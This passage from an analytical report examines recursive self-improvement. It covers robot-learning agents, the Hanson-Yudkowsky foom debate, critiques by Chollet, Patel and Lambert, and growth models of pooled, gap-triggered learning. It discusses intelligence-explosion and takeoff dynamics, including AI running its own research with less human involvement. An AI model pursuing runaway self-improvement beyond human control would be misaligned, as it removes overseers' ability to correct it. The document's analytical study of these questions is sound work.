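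ASPIRE's improvements also accumulated better. Success on unfamiliar long tasks rose as the library grew, reaching 31% with skills from 90 earlier tasks. On a real robot, the agent needed 6.6 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) to write a working program for lifting a can when given a skill from simulation, compared with 61.9 million without it. This comparison resembles the frozen-knowledge control, but the researchers chose which skill to supply, so it does not show that the agent would have found the right one itself.

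In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) have coding agents improve the control programs of real two-armed robots. People first help the agents build a reset procedure and a success check for each task, which then stay fixed. For delicate tasks, the reset places the robot at the start of the hardest part, such as inserting a pin. This avoids frontier lock, because every trial produces evidence about the step that most needs work.

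The agents completed tasks such as organizing pins and cutting a zip tie within eight attempts in 99% of trials. This figure does not measure success on the first try. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded only 44% of the time on each would reach 99% within eight. They are not independent, since the robot can respond to its earlier failures.

Xiao and colleagues also tested several robots at once, each with its own agent, and had all the agents share code. Learning to push a T-shaped block into place took about five hours with one robot and two with eight. With eight robots, a smaller share of each robot's time went into experiments, partly because the agents spent longer reading one another's work.

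A third system, *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026), shows that part of a harness can itself be improved. A coding agent revised the prompts, tools and control code of another agent that operates a robot, and success on unseen tests rose from 23.5% to 44.3%.

These projects show that coding agents can greatly improve robots when people supply informative failures and suitable tests. ENPIRE's designers did much of that work before the agents began improving the robots, whereas Wang was still repairing the harness after more than 100 rounds. None of the projects combined a 15-step task with instructions that depend on how objects are arranged, as Wang's did, so their results do not show that the fridge task was achievable.

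## What takeoff forecasts assume about where improvement happens

In the fridge experiment, coding agents could rewrite the robot's skills, but only people could repair the harness. The robot's rate of improvement therefore depended partly on how fast Wang worked. Forecasts of takeoff speed similarly depend on assumptions about which part of AI development holds progress back and whether AI can improve that part by itself. Some forecasters focus on the agent's own algorithms, and others on its knowledge, its surroundings or the computers it needs for experiments.

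### Yudkowsky: better algorithms, found by thinking

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects an argument that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began on a shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would at some point improve itself so fast that it far surpassed everything around it within weeks or even hours. He called this "foom" and added that his argument would still hold if it took two years.

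His main reason is that an AI could change the machinery it thinks with. Evolution built the human brain, people used their brains to develop science, and they use science to build bridges, but building a bridge doesn't improve the brain. An AI, however, could be given the task of finding a better way to store and retrieve memories. Once it finds one, it can replace the method in its own program and use the new one for all its later thinking, including its search for the next improvement.

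Yudkowsky compares this to reinvesting interest. A $100 bond that pays 10% a year yields $500 over 50 years if the owner spends the interest, and about $11,600 if the owner reinvests it. The first case follows *y* = *mt*, and the second follows *dy*/*dt* = *my*, which grows exponentially. The comparison shows why past trends may be a poor guide once a process's output feeds back into it, though he does not claim that such equations describe a real AI.

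Feedback can also fizzle out. An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and it can work on itself. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster, uses the time saved to find a further improvement a fifth as large, and so on. Its total gain goes from 20% to 24%, then 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%. If every improvement leads to *k* times as much further improvement, a first gain of 1 eventually produces

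$$1 + k + k^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-k} \qquad (k < 1).$$

For the compiler, *k* is 0.2 and the total is 1.25. If *k* were 0.9, the total would be 10, and if *k* were 1 or more, the total would have no limit.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, takes *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, a rate that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. With the same *k* from prompt neutrons alone, which are released immediately, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the reactor only as an illustration, but it shows that the speed of growth depends on the length of each cycle as well as on *k*. An agent that needs a month in a laboratory between improvements will grow slowly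 even if *k* is well above 1. Yudkowsky's fast scenario requires an AI that can reinvest its gains without such waits, for instance by rewriting its software or obtaining more computers over the internet.

Yudkowsky's evidence that returns stay high comes largely from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the later steps in human evolution did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. Natural selection is a blind search, yet its returns don't seem to have fallen steeply on the way to human intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that a designer with insight should do better. He thought a self-improving AI would either stall or race ahead, since a takeoff slow enough for people to follow would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate.

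Hanson's best reply is that better brain algorithms may not explain what separates people from chimpanzees. Language let people keep and pass on what others had discovered, and culture brings little benefit until a species can support enough of it. After that, knowledge accumulates even if brains stay the same. Hanson also objected to the argument that people's many mental flaws leave easy improvements for an AI to make. He wrote that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

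*Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)* points out that even an AI with full access to its own program would have to work out which of its parts caused a failure and which change would help. A surgeon who could rewire individual neurons would face the same difficulty. The essay therefore predicts that self-modification will bring only a modest speed-up over ordinary training, but leaves open whether large numbers of automated researchers could do more.

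### EURISKO and Cyc

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what to learn from EURISKO, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to design things such as computer chips and fleets of spaceships for the war game Traveller. Some of its heuristics proposed new heuristics and could operate on any rule, including themselves. It started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. It became Traveller champion without having played against a human before.

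EURISKO could therefore change part of its own improver, which puts it at Han and colleagues' level L2. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even with Lenat pruning its heuristics. Yudkowsky attributes this to a lack of insight. EURISKO changed its rules blindly or by simple procedures, so it searched slowly, and its *k* was below 1.

Lenat concluded instead that AI programs learn slowly because they contain so little knowledge. He started Cyc, a project in which people enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system has enough to read and ask questions on its own. Hanson found this plausible and thought that anyone who admired EURISKO as much as Yudkowsky did should take its designer's conclusion seriously.

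Yudkowsky called most of Cyc's knowledge fake. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc's statement that Paris is the capital of France would become a link between meaningless tokens. Hanson answered that people couldn't converse either if every word they spoke or heard were replaced with a random symbol. This is a fair objection to the test, but Cyc's record counts against Hanson's hopes for Cyc. He conceded in 2011 that it had a lot of content and still did not learn fast, and suggested that it might need more content or a different kind.

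The success of language models partly supports both sides. The models needed enormous amounts of content, but they acquired it through a general learning method rather than from people entering it by hand. EURISKO lacked both the content and the method, so its failure cannot show which matters more.

Where improvement happens affects how much a gap-triggered agent gains from each lesson. If Lenat was right that knowing more makes learning faster, an agent could speed up its learning by filling gaps, without rewriting its improver. BioAgent needed slightly less teaching time per gap in its second protocol, which is at most faint evidence of this effect.

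### Hanson: many small improvements across an economy

Hanson expected AI to advance through many modest improvements from many places. His main example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. Engelbart's group produced the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and demonstrated them in 1968. Yet the tools did not make the group radically more productive, even at improving its tools. The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

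Hanson made a similar argument about cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organized, and a complete theory of cities would let someone build a far better one. Nobody expects such a theory, because cities work through countless details that depend on one another. He thought minds also work this way.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not feed back strongly enough. He guessed that a computer made people about 10% better at the thinking that leads to better computers, which leaves *k* well below 1. He argued that the result would have been different if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson doubted the 10% figure, and neither had a measurement.

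Hanson counted only three events that had suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate of humanity's abilities: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each seemed to depend on better ways of sharing innovations, and each spread its gains more equally than the one before. Dozens of other new factors had come and gone without such an effect, so he did not expect self-modifying AI to cause a fourth jump merely because it was new. Yudkowsky objected that none of these events had allowed a mind to redesign itself, so they could not show what would happen when a mind did.

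Hanson also expected fast growth, and Yudkowsky cites an earlier paper of Hanson's in which AI lets the world economy double in somewhere between a month and a year. The two disagreed mainly over whether one system would pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought an AI would still have to get most of its improvements from others. The gap-triggered agents in this report fit his view better than Yudkowsky's, since they add skills one at a time and often need a teacher, model or tool that someone else made.

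### Chollet: the environment as the limit

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary, which describes the brain as one part of a larger system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. Chollet holds that the environment is what currently limits human intelligence, and that most of this intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilization.

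His argument is strongest where thinking has to wait for events. A biologist who thinks twice as fast still has to wait overnight for cells to grow, and still cannot run experiments that the laboratory is not equipped for. If only the biologist's brain improved, the biologist would soon be idle much of the time.

Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky called the idea "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee." People and chimpanzees live in the same physical world, so the environment alone can't explain the difference between them.

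He also said that the technology of 2017 would have looked like magic in 1517. That comparison partly supports Chollet, because people had much the same brains in both years but had accumulated more knowledge and equipment by 2017.

Go is a better counterexample, since Go programs had recently improved very quickly without redesigning themselves. A Go program can play against itself inside a computer, so it gains experience as fast as the computer can run. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of self-play. Chollet's limit is therefore weak for tasks that a computer can simulate accurately, and much stronger for washing plates, running drug trials or managing a company.

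### Patel: copies that share what they learn at work

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, agrees that experience is essential but thinks AI could collect it on an enormous scale. In June 2025 he wrote that language models are held back because they can't keep learning on the job. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more optimistic that a solution was near.

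Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes Patel's claim that solving continual learning could lead to a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even if "there's no more algorithmic progress." Copies of a model would work in different jobs and learn as people do, but they could also combine what they learned in a way people cannot. A million copies would gather about 2,700 years of experience in a day.

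This is gap-triggered learning with pooling. It can speed up without the agents getting better at learning, because more copies meet more gaps in the same time. If those copies also earn money that pays for more copies, the process reinforces itself through the economy, which is closer to Hanson's view than to Yudkowsky's.

The most serious difficulty is that many lessons are useful only where an agent learned them. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel counts shared knowledge among the main advantages of advanced AI, but thinks people underrate how many skills are specific to one company or setting. A lesson about one firm's accounts may be useless at another. He also notes that AI developers are training particular office skills into their models, which suggests that they don't expect the models to learn such skills at work soon. Pooling lessons that do transfer still brings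 diminishing returns, as in Hutter's model.

Patel calls the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck to the usefulness of current models. Zvi thinks less depends on removing it, and expects that even models stuck near their 2025 abilities would transform the economy as people built systems around their weaknesses. That transformation would not be an intelligence explosion, since the models themselves would not be getting better.

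### When automated research speeds up

Later forecasters turned Yudkowsky's question about feedback into a model of research with a parameter that they could try to measure. Let *A* be the capability of AI software and *R* the total research effort that has gone into it so far. The returns parameter *r* is the number of times *A* doubles when *R* doubles once, so in suitable units

$$A = R^{\,r}.$$

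When AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers, the effort they supply each month is proportional to their capability:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = cA = cR^{\,r}.$$

Whether progress speeds up depends on how two quantities change from one doubling of capability to the next:

- To double *A*, total effort *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the previous one.
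- After each doubling, the AI supplies effort twice as fast.

If *Tₙ* is the time that the *n*-th doubling takes, then

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}.$$

This ratio is below 1 exactly when *r* is above 1. Each doubling is then quicker than the last. When *r* equals 1, capability grows exponentially at a steady rate, and when *r* is below 1, it keeps growing but more and more slowly. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes a year:

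| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 39 months | 14.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 7.6 months | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3 months | 16 days |

The condition on *r* is stricter than Yudkowsky's condition on *k*. The output of a reactor with *k* just above 1 doubles at regular intervals, as capability does when *r* equals 1. When *r* is above 1, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Taken literally, the model then predicts infinite capability after a finite time, about nine years for *r* = 1.2. Software cannot improve without limit, so *r* has to fall eventually, and the model cannot predict where an explosion ends, although it can describe the start.

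In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) studied how much past research effort had improved algorithms and judged that *r* was more likely above 1 than below it. In a related paper the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last if *r* is 0.4, and about 40% less time if it is 3.6. The estimates therefore make acceleration plausible but fall far short of establishing it. They also come from a period when people did the research and computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from the growth in computing power.

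### Whether computing power holds research back

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computers, and automating the researchers does not add any. The standard model assumes that more thinking can make up for a fixed supply of computers. If that assumption is wrong, the effective value of *r* is lower than past records suggest.

The computer scientist's rule known as Amdahl's law shows how severe such a limit can be. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

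$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If four-fifths of a research project is thinking and programming and one-fifth is waiting for experiments, making the thinking and programming 100 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 4.8. Making them instantaneous would raise this only to 5.

Researchers can often substitute thinking for computing power. A better-chosen experiment may answer the same question on a smaller model, and more efficient algorithms let the same computers run more experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plentiful thinking can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of computers eventually caps progress, however much thinking is available.

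In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate how readily computing power and research labour can replace each other, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two could readily do so. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, the same data suggested that each input needed the other. The result depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which the companies' spending records do not show.

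In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Both results are compatible under Amdahl's law. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other work continued at its old speed, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require automating at least half the work. The calculation is rough, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and some of the work it leads still needs human supervision. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led each piece of work.

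The rapid rise in the share of work that is automated is more informative than its present size, because the effect on speed grows sharply as the share nears 100%. Fully automating 90% of the work could make it ten times as fast, and fully automating 99% could make it a hundred times as fast. The last few tasks that AI cannot do therefore matter a great deal, and a modest speed-up now is weak evidence about *r*, which describes what happens after AI has taken over the research.

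### Friction inside AI companies

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks many such tasks will remain. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. An explosion requires a closed loop in which each model brings larger improvements than the last and nothing is lost along the way. He expects friction to break all of these conditions.

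Part of the friction comes from aims that are hard to measure. Agents can already lower a model's error on a chosen test, but people may not find the resulting model more useful. The best researchers make many improvements work together without damaging other abilities. One of RSI-Env's agents, by contrast, got better at factual questions but worse at science. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance.

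Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher may get a great deal from three or four agents and still manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. An AI manager could assign the tasks instead, but Lambert expects it to have the same difficulty. Copies of one model tend to propose similar solutions, so a thousand of them may explore little more than a hundred would. People also decide who gets the computers, and Lambert doubts that a company would hand billions of dollars' worth of research computing to AI models without human involvement.

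In the research model, similar ideas and poorly chosen tasks mean that doubling an AI's capability less than doubles the useful effort it supplies. If useful effort grows as *A*^0.7 instead of *A*, each doubling of capability multiplies effort by about 1.6, and progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. At Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2, progress would then slow down instead of accelerating. The 0.7 is invented, and Lambert gives no figure, but fairly modest losses would be enough to cause this reversal.

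Lambert's argument is weaker where it assumes that people will stay in charge of everything important. Companies may keep choosing this, but no technical limit forces them to, and a company under competitive pressure could choose differently. He concedes that agents will soon run small experiments and help design models. He mainly doubts whether they will discover entirely new approaches, such as a way for models to keep learning after training.

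### Experience that research cannot replace

The research model has no separate term for data from the world. It treats *R* as effort that AI can supply from inside a data centre, so in the model, an AI with enough research ability could become better at anything. If some abilities need experience that comes only from time and contact with the world, the model will overestimate how quickly AI gains them.

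In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought accepts that a lack of data could slow an explosion. Today's algorithms might need millions of recorded examples for every job, and collecting them could take years or decades. But Forethought expects AI to become superhuman at AI research first, and then to invent algorithms that learn from far fewer examples. Human learning shows that this is possible. As Transformer notes, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed.

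Davidson, of Forethought, told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way" around shortages of data. Companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers. They also generate their own, which by some guesses takes about 20% of their computing power. Generating data works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, as Python does in Absolute Zero.

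Tom Reed, formerly of the research organization GovAI, gives the best argument on the other side, which is that some of the data needed for AI research do not exist yet. Running large computing clusters, choosing research directions and making chips depend on knowledge that people have never written down. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. The AI's developers would need months of recordings before they could start, their first attempt would probably fail, and they would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects delays like these to stretch a takeoff by several years.

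Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says there are currently few good experts in attacking AI systems to hire. His company needs them to train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and he warns that rushing the work will "just produce slop." Simulations do not easily solve the problem, because a model needs real experience of a messy situation before it understands it well enough to generate realistic examples.

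An agent could try to choose its experience more cleverly, as PowerPlay does. *Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)* doubts that this would help much with the most valuable abilities. Situations that test a plan lasting many years are rare, and even an agent that knows exactly which gap to fill must wait years to find out whether the plan worked.

The number of separate lessons an AI must learn matters more than the number of examples it needs to learn a task, although the two sides often argue about the examples. Hutter's learner needs only one example per lesson, and its learning still slows as new lessons become rarer. A more efficient algorithm could only reduce the examples per lesson to one, unless it could also infer new lessons from those it had already learned. Davidson expects this kind of generalization. He thinks an AI able to learn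 law, computer games and drug discovery quickly would have found a way of learning that carries over to new fields. Reed and McIntyre give examples of facts and skills that no outsider could infer, however intelligent, because they depend on how a particular factory or attack works.

Each side could be right about different kinds of work. Transformer finds that the two sides mostly agree that AI will eventually overcome these limits, but disagree about whether that will take months or perhaps five or 20 years. Even the optimists expect some delays after that. For example, an AI that had mastered medicine might still have to wait 60 years to confirm which drugs slow ageing.

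## The cases compared in one growth model

How long a shortage of experience delays an agent depends partly on how the agent meets and closes its gaps. The six cases answer the four questions about triggers, knowledge, changes and checks as follows:

| Case | What triggers learning? | Where does the missing knowledge come from? | What may the agent change in itself? | Who checks the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
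| Mistake-bound and KWIK learners | A wrong answer or an admission of ignorance | Someone who gives the right answer | Its list of possible rules | Nobody; the learner trusts the answer |
| Soar | An impasse | Its own search, or a teacher | Rules, facts, episodes and numerical values | Nobody; new rules take effect at once |
| PowerPlay | A task it has invented and cannot yet do | Its own search | The solver | The search, which retests old tasks |
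| AERA | A failed prediction or an unpredicted success | Its own observations | Models, priorities and thresholds | A monitor that scores models in use |
| Language-model agents | A failed task, from people or from the agent's own practice | The language model and trials in the software | Notes, skills, code or weights, depending on the system | Tests written by people, or another model |
| Robot-software agent | A failed step in a kitchen task | Coding agents and ready-made models | Task programs, skills and installed models | Simulated tests that people maintain |

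The trigger limits how many gaps an agent can meet. Soar, AERA and the learners from learning theory meet only the gaps that happen to come up in their tasks and surroundings. PowerPlay invents tasks without an outside goal, while RSIAgent, the language-model agent that practises before a test, invents them around a task that people have chosen. Wang's robot returned to the same few kitchen scenes in every round.

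How long each gap takes to close depends partly on where the missing knowledge comes from. Soar's internal search runs as fast as the computer allows, but AERA's interview agent had to learn at the pace of live conversation. Learning in simulation can still be slow. Wang reports that a round took one to three hours, and several hours more when the research agent had to look for a model.

Checking also takes time. PowerPlay may spend most of its time retesting old skills, while Soar does no checking, so any errors it learns take effect immediately. In all six cases, the designers kept at least part of the improver fixed, though some language-model agents could rewrite much of the rest.

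### A steady supply of tasks

A small growth model can show how much these differences matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to a real agent. Let *n* be the number of tasks that all copies of an agent have completed and shared, and *K* the number of lessons they have learned. If lessons are independent and the rare ones follow Zipf's law, as in Hutter's model, then, leaving out a constant,

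$$K = n^{1-b}.$$

The examples use *b* = 1/2 unless otherwise stated, so *K* is the square root of *n*. The agent learns 10 lessons from 100 tasks and 100 lessons from 10,000. Going from 10 lessons to 11 takes 21 more tasks, and going from 100 to 101 takes 201.

An agent that completes 100 tasks a month has 10 lessons after one month, 20 after four months and 100 after just over eight years. It never stops learning, but each doubling of its knowledge takes four times as long as the one before.

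Now suppose that this agent works alone for a year, and then 10,000 copies start work at the same pace and pool everything they learn:

| Time | Tasks completed | Lessons | Growth during the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a year alone | 1,200 | 35 | |
| One month with the copies | 1,001,200 | 1,001 | 29 times |
| Two months | 2,001,200 | 1,415 | 1.41 times |
| Three months | 3,001,200 | 1,732 | 1.22 times |

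The first month looks like the start of a takeoff, but growth then slows as it would for a single agent. Pooling gives a quick, one-time gain, so 10,000 copies learn 100 times as much as one over the same period, however long.

Most of the copies' work repeats what others have done. In their first month they complete a million tasks and learn fewer than a thousand new lessons.

Companies may soon be able to make such a jump. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that expert-level AI running at today's costs would give a single developer the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. In the growth model, multiplying the number of workers by a thousand multiplies the number of lessons learned in the same period by about 32.

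### When knowledge brings in more tasks

For growth to keep accelerating, knowledge has to increase the flow of tasks. A more capable agent may win more customers, earn money for more copies or finish each task sooner. Let the flow be proportional to *K* raised to the power *g*, so that

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = cK^g.$$

Since *n* = *K*² when *b* is 1/2, the number of tasks grows at the rate 2*K* × *dK*/*dt*. Substituting this gives

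$$\frac{dK}{dt} = \frac{c}{2}K^{g-1}.$$

The threshold between slowing and speeding up follows from the tasks that each doubling requires. To double *K*, the agent has to quadruple its total number of tasks, so each doubling takes four times as many new tasks as the last. The doubling time stays the same only if the flow also quadruples whenever *K* doubles, which means *g* = 2. For other values of *b*, the threshold is

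$$g = \frac{1}{1-b}.$$

Suppose an agent starts with 100 lessons and is learning at a rate of 100 a year:

| *g* | Effect of twice the knowledge on the flow of tasks | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 18 months | 6 years | 24 years |
| 1 | 2 times as many | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
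| 3 | 8 times as many | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |

At *g* = 1, the agent reinvests its gains in full proportion but still learns a constant 100 lessons a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* similarly assumes that research labour is proportional to the level of AI software, and it holds the supply of computers constant. If that level were a count of independent lessons, it would grow linearly. Forethought measures software differently, so whether its model produces an explosion depends on how capability rises with lessons.

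Soar shows that *g* can also be negative. Its learned rules slowed it down on magic squares, so it would have met fewer new problems in the same time. If doubling the knowledge halves the flow, *g* is −1 and *K* grows only as the cube root of time. But the rules saved time on syllogisms, so *g* can differ between tasks even for one learning method.

AERA's interview agent had a *g* close to zero while it watched, because its growing knowledge did not make people talk faster. An agent that learns from laboratory work or customers may have the same problem unless it can use its knowledge to get more laboratories or customers. AI research is more favourable, because an agent can write a change, run a test and learn the result within the data centre.

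### Looking for gaps, and failing to notice them

An agent can also change how many lessons it gets from each task. If it looks for gaps so well that every attempt finds a new one, *b* is zero and *K* equals *n*. With a constant flow, it learns at a steady rate. With *g* = 1, it learns exponentially, so the threshold for *g* falls from 2 to 1.

PowerPlay is designed to work this way, but each new skill may require a test of every old one. If so, total work grows as the square of the number of skills, as it does for an agent that waits for gaps to appear. The threshold then returns to 2, and the agent loses the benefit of looking for gaps.

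Checking need not take so much computation if the solver has separate parts, as PowerPlay's first experiments suggested on a small scale. But the number of lessons can rise quickly while the lessons get less useful. To prevent a long series of tiny speed-ups, Schmidhuber suggests accepting a speed-up only if it exceeds a minimum size. That would make lessons more comparable, although each would probably take longer to find.

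Language-model agents provide evidence on both sides. Zhu and colleagues compared RSIAgent's two stages of practice on four software tasks. The average score was 65.5% after broad practice alone. It was 56.5% after only the deeper practice on the target task and its difficulties, and the agent did worse on two of the four tasks than with no practice. With both stages, the average was 74.5%. With so few tasks, the exact differences mean little, but the results suggest that an agent should look for gaps beyond its current failure.

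R-Zero undermines the assumption that every such search finds a real gap. By its fifth round, most of the questions it kept for training were invalid, so its attempts produced fewer useful lessons even though it never ran out of questions.

An agent that waits for gaps may also fail to notice them. Suppose it notices only a quarter of them, at random. It then learns as much as a perfectly observant agent would from a quarter of the tasks. Because lessons grow with the square root of the number of tasks, it ends up with half as many. The loss is smaller than three-quarters because a missed gap can appear again, and the common lessons come up so often that the agent eventually learns nearly all of them.

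The loss is more serious when knowledge feeds back into the flow of tasks. At *g* = 2, an agent that notices a quarter of its gaps grows at a quarter of the rate, so each doubling takes almost three years instead of 8.3 months. Better detection would shorten the doubling time but wouldn't change the threshold at which growth becomes explosive.

These figures assume that the agent gets another chance to notice a gap it missed. If it can never notice three-quarters of its gaps, it learns only a quarter of the lessons, however long it works. A KWIK learner has such a blind spot if its list of possible rules leaves out the true one. RSIAgent created one when it saved a rule that missing information on a form was acceptable.

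### A better way of learning

Improvements to the learning method can do two very different things in the model. If an agent needs fewer examples to learn each lesson, it gets more lessons from the same tasks, but the gain is a constant factor. If it changes *b*, it also changes the threshold. Here is the effect on an agent with *g* = 1.5:

| *b* | Threshold for *g* | Each doubling, compared with the one before |
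|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 41% longer |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 12% longer |
| 0.33 | 1.5 | about the same |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 11% shorter |
| 0 | 1 | 29% shorter |

Lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.25 would turn slowing growth into explosive growth, even if nothing else about the agent improved. This is the best case in the model for recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, where the improver itself gets better.

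Lowering *b* is hard for an agent, because in Hutter's model *b* depends on how common the rare lessons are in its tasks. The agent could lower *b* by choosing tasks where those lessons come up more often, or through the kind of generalization that Davidson expects.

The experiments on improved improvers do not show which kind of gain they measured. SpecRSI's retrained improver gained more than the original, but either a constant factor or a lower *b* could produce that result. A longer comparison could distinguish between the two. If retraining lowered *b* from 0.5 to 0.4, the new improver would have about 1.6 times as many lessons as the original after 100 tasks, 2.5 times as many after 10,000 and four times as many after a million. With a constant factor, the ratio would stay the same as the number of tasks grew.

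A constant-factor speedup can still matter if the agent keeps finding new ones. If each gain in knowledge speeds up learning again, the effect is like a higher *g*. But an agent that improves its method only once just moves further along the same slowing curve.

### How lessons relate to the returns parameter

The exponent 1 − *b* has the same form as the returns parameter *r*. When the number of tasks doubles, the number of lessons doubles 1 − *b* times. The return in lessons is therefore 1 − *b*, which is 0.5 in the model and below 1 whenever *b* is positive.

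Published estimates of *r* are higher. Chan and colleagues cite central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. Those values concern capability, however, which may grow faster than the number of lessons. If doubling the lessons doubles capability *m* times, then

$$r = m(1-b).$$

When AI does the research, the flow of tasks is proportional to capability, so *g* equals *m*. The condition *g* > 1/(1 − *b*) then becomes *m*(1 − *b*) > 1, which is the familiar condition *r* > 1. The two models therefore have the same threshold and differ only in what is counted.

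With *b* = 1/2, an *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 requires an *m* between 2.4 and 3.8, which means that doubling the number of lessons would have to make the AI between five and fourteen times as capable. That could happen if lessons combine well, as a new training method and better data might. None of the six cases includes a measurement of *m*, and without one we can't infer an explosion from the growth of a skill library.

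In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) warns against treating capability as a single quantity. More efficient AI can do more research on the same computers, but only on tasks that AI can already perform. More capable AI can perform a larger share of the tasks, but must divide the same computers among them. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires returns above 1 for both. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both ranges extend well below 1.

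An agent with a growing library can run into either limit. If it keeps acquiring skills but can't make more attempts, it meets few new gaps. If it can make millions of attempts but can't perform some essential kind of task, as with Wang's robot and the top shelf, the extra attempts fail at that task.

### What the model leaves out

The assumption that lessons are independent is wrong for most of the cases. Take ten lessons that each come up once in 100 tasks. If an agent can learn them in any order, it needs about 290 tasks to learn them all. If each lesson stays hidden until the agent has learned the one before, it needs about 1,000.

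Such chains also limit pooling. If 10,000 copies do one task each, they will almost certainly meet all ten independent lessons in one round. They would need ten rounds to learn the chain, even with another million copies, because they have to share each lesson before any copy can meet the next.

The fridge task had this structure, since failures at the first step hid gaps in the later steps. Wang also found that repeating tasks had stopped producing evidence. The fridge and cabinet runs were identical for more than a dozen rounds, and the coding agent received problems it had already seen over 20 times. Such tasks take up time but should not count towards *n*, since they offer no chance of a new lesson.

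Not every stored item should count towards *K* either. The robot never used any of the 11 models that the research agent first registered in the final rounds. An agent can appear to be learning steadily while the knowledge it uses stays the same.

In AERA, lessons can instead reveal more gaps, because better models make more predictions that can fail. If this effect were strong enough, *b* could fall below zero, and the agent would learn more lessons from each task than from the one before. AERA's interview experiments did not measure this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat *b* = 1/2 as a limit on all agents.

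The supply of lessons may also be finite. A halving learner with 1,024 possible rules can learn from at most ten mistakes, however many tasks it receives. If the supply is finite, the Zipf formula is a poor description of everything after the early stages.

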